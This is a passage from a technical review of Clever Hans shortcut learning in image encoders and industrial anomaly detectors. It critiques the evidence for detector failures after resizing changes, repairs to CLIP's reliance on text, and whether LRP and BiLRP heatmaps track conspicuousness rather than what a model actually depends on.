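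Flagging every test image as defective would give an F1 above 0.9 for capsules and pills, but for none of the other thirteen categories. The study probably selected those two because so many of their test images are defective. Kauffmann and colleagues call the F1 scores "unexpectedly high" and look for the strategy behind them, but a low threshold is enough to explain the scores for capsules and pills.

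The average results also suggest a low threshold. An F1 of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed implies a precision of about 0.88. If those averages applied to all 403 defective and 100 good test images together, the detector would have flagged roughly half of the good ones. The low rate of missed defects before the change therefore came with a false-alarm rate that few factories would accept.

The new resizing method may have done little harm to the capsule detector. Its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.73, but a detector that flagged 65% of the capsule images at random would also score 0.73. The fall could therefore mean that a detector with almost no ability to recognise defective capsules flagged fewer of them. Wood is by far the best case for the Clever Hans account. The detector worked well at first, both studies' explanations pointed to the grain, and F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67, well below the score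 for flagging every image.

### Do the ℓ1 and ℓ4 results support the explanation?

The variants of D2Neighbors provide a further test because they give different weight to small differences spread over the whole image. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, while noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With ℓ1, the defect adds 1 to the distance and the noise adds 10. With ℓ2, each adds 1. With ℓ4, the defect still adds 1, but the noise adds only 0.01. If widespread fine detail is the problem, the change should reduce F1 most for ℓ1 and least for ℓ4. The average losses in F1 follow that order, at 0.19 for ℓ1, 0.12 for ℓ2 and 0.08 for ℓ4.

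This order comes almost entirely from capsules, where the losses were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.02. In the other four categories, the losses averaged about 0.11, 0.10 and 0.11, so the choice of distance made little difference. According to the supplement, ℓ4 was generally the most resilient across categories, but ℓ4 lost more than ℓ2 on bottles, pills and toothbrushes. Capsules fit the explanation, because their defects are small and the rough surface they lie on produces noise all over the image. But they are also the category where the detector was barely better than flagging everything.

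### PatchCore's toothbrushes

PatchCore matters more in practice than D2Neighbors because it is a serious industrial method. It passes an image through a fixed network trained earlier (a WideResNet50), takes the features $\phi_k(x)$ at each position $k$ and looks up the most similar patch in a memory bank of normal patches $u_j$. The anomaly score is the distance for the most unusual patch:

$$o(x) = \max_k \min_j \|\phi_k(x) - u_j\|.$$

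PatchCore's score depends on only one patch, so noise spread over the whole image should affect it less than it affects D2Neighbors. Even so, PatchCore's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Most of the drop came from toothbrushes, where an F1 of 0.64 means it missed at least 11 of 30 defective brushes. Without toothbrushes, the average fell by only about 0.02.

Kauffmann and colleagues explained D2Neighbors and then predicted its failure, but they interpreted PatchCore's failure only after seeing it. They present no heatmaps or frequency analysis for PatchCore. In the main text, they attribute its drop in performance to irrelevant high-frequency components. In the supplement, they suggest that PatchCore reacts strongly to the pattern of bristles, and that antialiasing weakens the thin, bent bristles that make a brush defective, so their signal no longer gets through the network.

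If antialiasing weakened the bent bristles, it removed evidence of the defect itself, and a detector that depended on that evidence was using a valid cue. Its failure would then come from losing relevant detail rather than from a Clever Hans effect. However, PatchCore detected the defective brushes very well with a blur layer in front of it during both training and testing, so the defect remains visible in smoother images. That would fit a mismatch between training and test images better than a loss of information.

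The set-up also put PatchCore at a disadvantage. The group notes that its F1 scores differ from the published ones mainly because of the resizing method. PatchCore users would not ordinarily train it on grainy images and then deploy it on smooth ones.

### Detectors under other changes in imaging

Changes in lighting, background and camera position in factories usually cause false alarms rather than missed defects. *NFAD* (2026) describes how such changes move good items away from what the detector has learned as normal. D2Neighbors missed defects because antialiasing removed fine detail from the new images. Training on smooth images and deploying on grainy ones should raise every anomaly score and cause false alarms, though the Berlin group did not test this.

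Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of lighting in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, which introduced a successor to MVTec AD with more than 8,000 images of eight inspection tasks. No method they tested reached an average of 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well the flagged pixels cover each defect at a limited rate of false alarms. *SPARC* (2026) reports 92.7% for PatchCore on the old dataset and 53.8% on the new one, but warns that the gap reflects both changed conditions and harder products and defects.

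Two of the new dataset's test sets allow a fairer comparison, because MVTec, which publishes the dataset, photographed the same scenes for both, once under regular lighting and once under varied lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports results for both sets using a strict version of AU-PRO that allows at most 5% false alarms. At 256 by 256 pixels, PatchCore fell from 28.8% to 26.0% under varied lighting, and EfficientAD, another industrial detector, fell from 30.8% to 19.2%. At 512 by 512 pixels, PatchCore fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. A third method, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its score, according to *SuperAD* (2025).

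Some of these losses could again come from the choice of threshold. If dark images get higher anomaly scores than bright ones, no single threshold suits a set that contains both. Liang and Osorio Rivera avoided this problem by evaluating each lighting condition separately. They tested INP-Former, a detector that rebuilds an image's features from a few typical patterns found in the same image. With its default settings, underexposure lowered AUROC by 4.0 points and AU-PRO by 4.7 points, while overexposure had little effect. Poor lighting can therefore make the detector worse at ranking defects above normal examples. The results are noisy because they come from one training run and only 4 to 12 good images per product and condition.

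Artificial image changes tend to harm detectors' performance much more than real ones do. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), PatchCore's AUROC averaged 91.6% on three groups of industrial data and fell to 74.4% after perturbations such as noise, blur and colour changes. Another detector fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than chance. On AeBAD, a dataset with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle, PatchCore fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) cites earlier work warning that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. The same caution applies to the resizing test, which simulated a software update on benchmark images.

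None of these experiments identified which features the detectors relied on. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) comes closer because it changed the background, which is clearly irrelevant to whether a bottle is broken. It replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures and kept the products and defects. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, with false responses especially noticeable in the corners of the images. This supports the general claim that irrelevant parts of an image affect anomaly scores, although it tested the background and not the fine detail that the frequency analysis had exposed.

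## Did removing the exposed features prevent the failures?

If a logo causes a classifier's mistakes, deleting the part of the encoder that detects the logo should prevent them and hardly change accuracy on ordinary pictures, while deleting other parts of the same size should not help. Deletion is therefore both a repair and a test of the explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues tried it on CLIP's truck classification and on the anomaly detectors. They report no repair for the fish pictures or for PubMedCLIP's X-rays, where this test would have been most useful because nobody had edited the text.

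### Deleting feature maps from CLIP

A feature map is the output of one filter at every position in the picture. In an early layer of CLIP, encoder.relu3, the group deleted the maps that responded most to text. They then repeated the truck test on 400 pictures, with and without the inserted logo.

| Maps deleted | Accuracy, original | Accuracy with logo | Net pictures lost to the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
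| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |

Deleting a single map recovered 13 of the 18 pictures, so most of the logo's effect on accuracy depended on that map. With twenty maps deleted, the logo still made no difference, but the classifier got 15 more of the original pictures wrong. On pictures with the logo, it then got only three more right than the unrepaired CLIP.

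The results on the original pictures are also relevant to the preprint's claim that CLIP's high accuracy came partly from detecting a logo. If it did, deleting the logo's maps should have lowered accuracy on those pictures, but deleting up to ten maps did not. The classifier may have used other features instead. The preprint describes the classifiers as built on the pruned encoder, which suggests that the group trained a new one each time.

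The preprint does not explain how the group measured a map's response to text. It also does not mention deleting random maps as a control, or using separate data to decide how many maps to delete. The main results come from deleting five maps, which gave the highest accuracy on the original pictures and tied for the highest on pictures with the logo. The choice of five probably matters little, since deleting ten did almost as well.

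The lack of a control matters more. Filters in an early layer cover only a small part of the image and usually respond to edges and strokes, not to words. Deleting any map that responds to fine, high-contrast detail might weaken a small logo more than a large truck. The repair would then work even if the deleted maps were not specific to text. Deleting maps that respond equally strongly to other fine detail, such as leaves or gravel, would help to settle this. A count of how many other trucks CLIP still classified as garbage trucks after pruning would also help, but the preprint doesn't give one.

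### Blurring the detectors' input

For the anomaly detectors, the group applied a Gaussian blur to both the training and test images. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 by 11 pixels around it. The table shows F1 after the resizing method was changed, with and without the blur, next to the score for flagging every image.

| Category | D2Neighbors (ℓ2), without / with blur | PatchCore, without / with blur | Flagging everything |
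|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Capsule | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Pill | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Toothbrush | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.64 / 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Wood | 0.67 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.86 |
| **Average** | **0.80 / 0.93** | **0.85 / 0.96** | **0.88** |

The other versions of D2Neighbors also recovered, from 0.74 to 0.92 for ℓ1 and from 0.83 to 0.93 for ℓ4. PatchCore did slightly worse on wood with the blur, although according to the supplement the blur helped every model in every category. The capsule score of 0.92 is barely better than the score from flagging everything.

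The recovery confirms that the harmful difference between the two resizing methods was in the fine detail, but it doesn't show that the detector had been relying on the wrong features. Blurring makes the two versions of an image nearly the same, so the old threshold works again. This would happen even if the detector had always ranked the items correctly. To separate the two explanations, one would compare blurring with resetting the threshold on unblurred images.

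The results with the old resizing method are better evidence because the training and test images already matched. D2Neighbors' score on toothbrushes rose from 0.93 to 0.98, or from about four mistakes in 42 images to one. PatchCore's average rose from 0.92 to 0.97, although its score on wood fell from 0.98 to 0.95. So some of the fine detail did interfere with finding defects. But for PatchCore, much of that detail may be the grain from nearest-neighbour resizing, which its users would normally avoid. The preprint does not report how PatchCore performs when trained and tested on smoothly resized images, with and without the blur.

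### What does a blur cost?

A blur removes fine detail whether or not it matters. Suppose the filter has a standard deviation of two pixels, a typical value for this size (the preprint doesn't give one). The squared size of a difference, which is what D2Neighbors adds up, then shrinks as follows:

| Difference from a normal image | Share left after the blur |
|---|---|
| Random noise in each pixel | 2% |
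| Pinhole, one pixel | 2% |
| Long scratch, one pixel wide | 14% |
| Long stripe, 30 pixels wide | 92% |

The blur removes most of the scratch's signal but even more of the noise, so a detector limited mainly by noise may find the scratch more easily than before. However, the blur doesn't reduce some other variation, such as lighting, which can then hide the scratch. If the scratch adds 5 to the anomaly score and lighting changes the scores of good items by up to 2, the scratch is easy to detect. After the blur, the scratch is hard to detect because it adds only 0.7, while lighting still changes the scores by up to 2.

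A blur that helps with bottles could hide a hairline crack or a pulled thread in a carpet. Kauffmann and colleagues report the blur only for the five categories in which D2Neighbors had scored well, and only for one filter size. Those categories do not include carpets, screws or fabrics. The blur did little harm in the categories they reported, but it may do more on products whose defects are mostly fine detail.

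### Averaging several detectors

The group's earlier study took a different approach, which requires no decision about what to remove. In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the scores of the kernel density model, the autoencoder and the deep one-class model:

$$o_{\text{combined}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(o_{\text{density}}(x) + o_{\text{auto}}(x) + o_{\text{deep}}(x)\bigr).$$

They first rescaled each score to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images. They reasoned that the three detectors have different weaknesses, so an anomaly that one misses may still get a high score from another.

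The average AUROC across the fifteen MVTec AD categories was 63.6 for the kernel density model, 63.1 for the autoencoder and 87.9 for the deep one-class model. The combined detector, whose average is plotted but not given as a number, had a lower average than the deep model. It ranks first in the study only when the Clever Hans score is also counted.

That ranking is weak support. The Clever Hans score is AUROC minus the overlap, and lower is better, so a detector can improve its score by getting worse at detection. If AUROC falls from 88 to 80 while the overlap stays at 20, the score improves from 68 to 60. The study shows heatmaps in which the combined detector draws on a wider range of features, and these more often include the defect. But it never tested the combination under changed conditions, where relying on the wrong features should do harm. Averaging detectors also gives worse results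 when one of them is bad, as the kernel density model was in several categories.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Later work on CLIP comes closer to a proper causal test. *Dyslexify* (2025) studies versions of CLIP built on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and collect information from them in a summary vector, the class token. They do this through many attention heads, each with its own weighting of the patches. The study pasted text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

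$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)},$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$.

The method goes through the heads from the highest score down. It switches off a head if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by one percentage point. To switch off a head, it sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero, without retraining the model.

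The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for five model sizes, the largest with more than a billion parameters. CLIP chose among the class names, without a trained classifier. The last column shows results for a simple alternative, which detects text in the image and blurs it before passing the image to an unmodified CLIP.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures | Misleading text | Misleading text, blurred |
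|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off the same heads also helped with other kinds of text. On three image datasets with misleading words, mostly on sticky notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. On ordinary images, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, for ViT-L on aircraft types. In the skin lesion model, switching off heads raised accuracy on melanoma images with misleading text from 62.1% to 81.4%, close to the 84.1% the model reached without the text.

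The study also varied how much attention the selected heads gave to the picture instead of switching them off. The effect of the text weakened as that attention decreased. This gradual response is good evidence that the heads carry information about the text. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted whole maps, so their results don't provide evidence this fine-grained.

The method is less certain to fix the garbage truck errors. A misleading word names a wrong class, but the logo caused errors because the classifier had learned to associate it with garbage trucks. Still, the ViT-B head with the highest text score also reacted to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures, so it may well react to logos. The Berlin group's CLIP is a ResNet-50, which has attention heads only in its final layer.

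### Finding the heads without labels

The search in *Dyslexify* needs pictures with class labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, look for the same kind of head without them. They train a small network to break each head's output into many features that are rarely active, then collect the pictures that activate each feature most. Their Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity among those $N$ pictures:

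$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\bigl(\Phi(x_i), \Phi(x_j)\bigr).$$

The method scores each feature by how closely the images that activate it resemble each other. A feature for Siamese cats scores high, while a feature for lettering scores low because it responds to book covers, bottles and street signs, which have little else in common. The method then switches off the heads in the late layers whose features score unusually low. An alternative score measures how strongly pasted text activates each feature.

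The group tested the removal on ImageNet-100 and on a new set of pictures to which an image-editing model had added misleading text in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. The figures are averages over five sizes of CLIP, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 81.5% | 57.7% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 75.3% |
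| Clarity Score, only when active | 81.4% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution score | 81.1% | 76.7% |

With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, ViT-bigG lost more than the average on ordinary pictures. Its loss was 2.9 points according to the main text and 3.3 according to the appendix, although the abstract gives a loss of up to 1%. The version in the fourth row of the table reduced the loss to 0.4 points by switching off a selected head only when its output is larger than is usual for pictures without text. This version still needs some labels, because Liu and colleagues set its trigger level by maximising accuracy on labelled pictures with misleading text.

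Another weakness of the Clarity Score is that it relies on pictures with text having little else in common, but CLIP represents two pictures similarly if they contain the same word. When Liu and colleagues pasted words from a set of five onto the pictures used for scoring, the correlation between a head's rank and the actual benefit of switching it off fell from 0.61 to 0.17 for ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero for ViT-H. An X-ray collection in which the same few letters recur could cause the same problem. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which learns without captions, avoided this drop.

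### What if nobody knows the feature?

All these repairs targeted a feature that was already suspected, either text in CLIP or fine detail in the anomaly detectors. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined how well corrections work when the spurious feature isn't known in advance. They compared five ways of correcting an image classifier, using few training images and a very strong link between the spurious feature and the class. The link was also present in the validation data, as it usually would be in practice.

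Four of the five methods need group labels, which record for at least some images whether the spurious feature is present:

- Group DRO trains the model to do better on the group where it does worst.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on a small set in which the groups are balanced.
- P-ClArC removes the direction in the model's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature.
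- RR-ClArC penalises the model during training for being sensitive to that direction.

To test the four methods without these labels, Delzer and Bender ran them again with labels from SpRAy, the automatic clustering of heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the aeroplane pictures. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with groups of very few images. Having so few images also made it hard to choose a method's settings. If a validation set has only three garbage trucks without a logo, one lucky prediction raises the accuracy on that group by 33 points.

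The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It copies an image with the smallest change that flips the model's decision, and adds such copies to the training set. If erasing a logo changes the prediction from "garbage truck" to "pickup", the copy without the logo can go into the training set with the label "garbage truck". Nobody has to suspect the logo beforehand, but someone or something still has to recognise that the copy shows a garbage truck.

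CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently, and the methods that use explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The study corrected classifiers for one task at a time, so its ranking may not hold for encoders.

Pairwise explanations could help at the stage where SpRAy struggled, because they can expose a logo without group labels, though someone still has to look at the pairs and notice it. If the spurious feature is a difference in contrast or scanner noise, the lines they draw between regions may not reveal it, and there would be no obvious set of maps or heads to delete.

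### Repair the encoder or each classifier?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the encoder. Otherwise every team that builds a classifier on it has to find and fix the same flaw, and a known flaw can persist for a long time because retraining a large encoder is expensive. Deleting five maps once is less work than correcting a hundred classifiers, and some of the classifiers' owners may never hear of the problem.

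However, the encoder's publisher doesn't know what every user needs. Text is irrelevant to sorting trucks, but a system needs it to read street signs, identify books by their covers or check labels on medicine. *Dyslexify* tested its modified models on recognising printed words, and their scores fell by between 8 and 30 percentage points. ViT-B fell from 55.5% to 25.0% when it had to choose from a short list of words. The paper advises against using these models where reading matters. Switching off heads only when they are active would still impair the reading of street signs, because the signs would activate them.

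The same applies to the people in the fish pictures. An encoder that ignored people would be better for some fish classifiers but useless for finding pedestrians.

Dyslexify stops the selected attention heads from writing to the class token but leaves the patch vectors unchanged. Systems that also use the patch vectors, including many models that answer questions about images, could still rely on text in the image.

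Repairing the classifier preserves the encoder's abilities and can take little compute if the classifier is linear. DFR, for instance, retrains only one layer. The hard part is getting enough examples that break the link, such as garbage trucks without logos and other trucks with them. Another option for text is to blur the writing before the picture reaches the encoder. Blurring beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes on ImageNet-100 with misleading text and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. It requires running a text detector on every picture, but each user can turn it on or off.

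When some users need a feature, such as text, it makes more sense to offer a repaired encoder alongside the original than to replace the original. A permanent repair is easier to justify for a feature that hardly any application needs, such as the grain from a poor resizing method.

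## Could the explanations highlight conspicuous features that the models do not depend on?

A heatmap might highlight a white logo on a dark truck because the logo stands out, even if the model's output hardly depends on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility on image classifiers and concluded that conspicuousness explains most of what five popular methods highlight. Two of the five were versions of LRP. BiLRP multiplies LRP heatmaps, so the objection could also apply to the Berlin results.

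### The same watermark in three kinds of training

The group made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each class. The third had no watermarks. The group trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

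They then made a copy of each test picture with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. From the relevance $R_i$ of each pixel they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{mean of } |R_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean of } |R_i| \text{ over the whole picture}}.$$

The table shows AUROC in percent and the importance on watermarked pictures for two versions of LRP, averaged over cats and dogs. An importance of 1 means that the watermark's pixels get no more relevance than the average pixel. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator of the basic rule, while LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently.

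| Watermark in training | AUROC, watermark tied to class | AUROC, watermark unrelated to class | AUROC, no watermark | Importance, LRP-ε | Importance, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated to class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, and they lost 13 points when the link between watermark and class was broken. Yet LRP highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. On pictures without a watermark, the importance of the same area was between 1.0 and 1.2. A simple edge filter, which does not use any network, gave the watermark a score of 1.7.

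The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was tied or unrelated to class in training explained 2% or 3%.

If these results hold more widely, a highlighted logo is weak evidence that a classifier has learned a shortcut. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on a logo, and heatmaps highlight it for all 10 and for 80 of the other 90. Then only 10 of the 90 classifiers with a highlighted logo rely on it, or 11%, which is barely more than the 10% we would have guessed without a heatmap.

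### Do the heatmaps really contain so little information?

The figure of 3% somewhat understates how much the heatmaps differ. Clark and colleagues calculated it from test pictures with and without the watermark together, and the pictures without one add variation unrelated to what the networks learned about watermarks. A rough calculation for the watermarked pictures alone, using the published means and standard errors, gives about 15% for LRP-ε and 19% for LRP-αβ.

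If one watermarked picture is explained for the networks that learned the shortcut and another for those that saw the watermark equally often on cats and dogs, the first will show the higher importance about three times in four. Guessing would be right half the time. This rate is optimistic for someone with a single network, because the scores are averages over five. Without a second network for comparison, they also couldn't tell whether a value of 1.9 is high.

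LRP assigned the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. The watermark did affect these networks. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean pictures to 87.1 when half of each class had a watermark, and to 84.7 when mostly dogs had it. The unfamiliar watermark may have pushed pictures towards "cat", which would lower AUROC most when mostly dogs had it. LRP may therefore have correctly shown that the output depended on the watermark, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to associate the watermark with a class.

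This distinction weakens the objection for an encoder. The claim is that the logo contributes to CLIP's similarity score, which is a problem for sorting trucks whether or not logos were informative in CLIP's training. This doesn't require CLIP to have learned a link between logos and the label "garbage truck", which it was never given.

The results for networks trained with the watermark equally often in both classes are harder to explain away. Their AUROC was nearly the same with and without watermarks, but LRP still gave the watermark 1.7 times the average importance.

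### How a network can highlight a watermark and ignore it

One possible reason is that the network has to remove the watermark to see what is underneath. Suppose pixel A shows a dog's fur with the watermark on top, and pixel B shows only the watermark. A network can recover the fur by subtracting B from A. Statisticians call B a suppressor, since it carries no information about the class but helps to clean up a pixel that does. With a fur value of 2, the contributions are:

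| Strength of the watermark | Pixel A | Pixel B | Output | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | −6 | 2 | 14 |

The output is always 2, so the network does not depend on the watermark. But the absolute relevance of the two pixels grows as the watermark becomes more conspicuous. Adding the signed contributions gives the right answer in every row.

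Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so some of the importance they measured could come from contributions that cancel out. BiLRP keeps the signs, and Kauffmann and colleagues pooled pixels into patches before drawing any lines. This removes most of the effect if A and B fall into the same patch, but the effect remains if they fall into different patches. However, learning this subtraction would not have helped the networks trained without watermarks, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

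The way brightness is coded can also affect the explanations. The group retrained their networks on the same pictures with the colour code inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The networks classified cats and dogs as well as before, but LRP-ε now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it, while LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance with the watermark.

A network with a single input pixel shows how this can happen. If the output is $wx$ and a bright pixel has the value $x = 0.9$, LRP assigns $0.9w$ to it. Under the inverted code, the pixel becomes $x' = 1 - x = 0.1$, and the same output is $w - wx'$. LRP now assigns $-0.1w$ to the pixel, and the constant $w$ is not assigned to any pixel. The pixel's relevance is nine times smaller in magnitude, although the network computes the same function.

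*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes LRP as a linear approximation of the network around a reference input. For the simplest version of BiLRP, with $\gamma = 0$, Eberle and colleagues use a reference image whose values are all close to zero. The programmer chooses which colour counts as zero, and that choice can determine whether the explanation highlights a white logo or a black one.

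A second experiment by Clark and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, making animals darker and vehicles lighter in one version of the data. The AUROC of networks trained on that version fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness was no longer associated with the class. But the importance that four of the five explanation methods gave to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth method, Deconvolution, responded to lightness changes only in the networks for which lightness had been a clue.

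### Why did BiLRP link the logos only for CLIP?

BiLRP linked the garbage trucks' logos for CLIP but not for the other three models. If conspicuousness alone determined what the explanations highlight, the same logo should be highlighted for every model, because conspicuousness is a property of the picture. The source tag on the horse photographs gave a similar contrast between the Fisher-vector classifier and the deep network.

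This reply shows that the explanations depend on the model, but that could be because of the model's architecture. CLIP's ResNet-50 has a different final layer from the others and a modified first stage. LRP might produce heatmaps that favour lettering in such a network, whether or not the embedding depends on lettering. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks of the same design that differed only in their training data.

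The t-SNE maps and the classification test do not use heatmaps, so they provide a separate check on BiLRP. In both, the inserted logo made a clear difference only for CLIP. An edge filter would have highlighted the logo for all four models, so BiLRP provided information that the image alone could not. But this is only one success, and a random choice among the four models would have picked CLIP a quarter of the time.

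Deleting the text-sensitive maps removed the logo's effect on accuracy, which also supports the view that CLIP depends on text. But the group chose those maps by how strongly they responded to text, without using the lines BiLRP drew between the two trucks, so the deletion doesn't test BiLRP.

In the fish pictures, BiLRP highlighted people for three encoders, but only Barlow Twins showed a reasonably clear drop in accuracy on pictures with people. Clark and colleagues would expect a large, conspicuous feature such as a person to dominate the explanation while making little difference to accuracy. But we would expect the same result if the encoder does respond to people and the classifier cancels out that response, and the published results can't separate the two possibilities.

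An experiment without a classifier could test whether the models depend on the highlighted features. If BiLRP attributes 6 points of a pair's similarity score of 7 to the two logos, painting over both logos should leave a score of about 1. If the score stays near 7, the explanation was wrong. Repeating this for a few hundred pairs, with patches of equal size painted elsewhere as a control, would show how reliable the explanations are. The preprint reports changes in accuracy but not this comparison.

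Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simple network design with three convolutional layers, used each method's default settings, and did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs themselves received. An animal could have received as much as the watermark or more. ResNet-50 is much deeper than their network, and the Berlin group used a different LRP setting. Since LRP-ε and LRP-αβ moved in opposite directions under the inverted colour code, it is hard to predict how the Berlin setting would have behaved.

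### Is the problem worse for pairs?

The 2026 experiments do not include pairwise explanations, where a bias could be larger because BiLRP multiplies the relevance scores from the two pictures. If LRP gives the logo twice the average relevance in each picture, the product for two logo pixels is four times the product for two average pixels.

Whether such products add up or cancel depends on their signs. Suppose an encoder has 2,048 dimensions, and LRP wrongly assigns the logo +1 or −1 at random in each. If the other picture contains a different conspicuous object whose signs are also random, about half of the products are negative, and their sum typically has a magnitude of around 45. If both pictures contain the same logo, LRP will probably make the same mistake in both, in which case every product is +1 and the sum is 2,048.

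So multiplication offers some protection when two unrelated features are conspicuous, but none when the same logo appears in both pictures, which is the case that matters for the garbage trucks. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that LRP makes this kind of error in CLIP, but the example is a reason not to assume that BiLRP avoids the problem because it explains pairs of images.

### BiLRP against a known answer

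There is usually no way to know the correct explanation of a neural network's output. To get around this, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand and trained a network to copy it. The rule counts the matches between two six-digit sequences, so the correct explanation is the set of matching pairs. They encoded each digit as ten numbers and correlated the numbers for different digits to make the task less trivial. After 10,000 training steps, the network's mean squared error was about 0.001.

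BiLRP's explanations were closer to the correct ones, measured by cosine similarity, than those of three simpler methods. Hessian × Product came second. It is a gradient-based method that multiplies each pair of input values by how strongly the score responds to changing both together. It found many of the matches but also reported negative contributions that did not exist. The other two methods did much worse, and one did not distinguish matching digits from mismatched ones because it does not use the network's output.

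Hessian × Product is the same as BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, so BiLRP's advantage came from choosing a better $\gamma$. Eberle and colleagues used 0.09 in this test, where they could see which values worked because they knew the correct explanation. SimCLR and CLIP have no known correct explanation to tune $\gamma$ against. Zennit's default is 0.25.

A later test used a language model. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, trained BERT to count the nouns and proper nouns that two sentences have in common. The correct explanation links each shared noun to its counterpart and nothing else. The scores are cosine similarities to that explanation, where 1 is a perfect match:

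| Method | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Comparing the word embeddings directly | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

This test addresses the objection more directly because the sentences contain decoys. If both sentences contain the verb "runs", the two words match perfectly but should not count. A direct comparison of embeddings linked identical words of every kind, while BiLRP was better at leaving out those that were not nouns. BiLRP can therefore ignore at least some obvious matches that the model does not use. Its score of 0.81 is still imperfect, but some of the errors may come from the model, which did not count perfectly on new sentences.

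Vasileiou and Eberle also tested several language models on ordinary sentences. They started with an empty sentence, added words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly its embedding approached that of the full sentence. It did so faster with BiLRP's order than with the other methods' orders or a random one.

Neither test used photographs. No digit in the first test stands out from the others, and the decoys in the second are ordinary words of the same size and colour as the rest. Both networks also learned a simple rule that the researchers had chosen, whereas nobody knows what rule SimCLR or CLIP follows. The digit network had 50 output dimensions and ordinary ReLU layers, and it lacked the batch normalization of a ResNet-50 and the attention in CLIP's final layer.

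A comparable test for images would be to train an encoder on pictures with two logos of equal size and brightness. One logo would be the same in both views of a picture and so help to match them, and the other would be chosen at random for each view. A good explanation should link only the first kind, even in pairs of pictures that happen to share both.

### White letters on an X-ray

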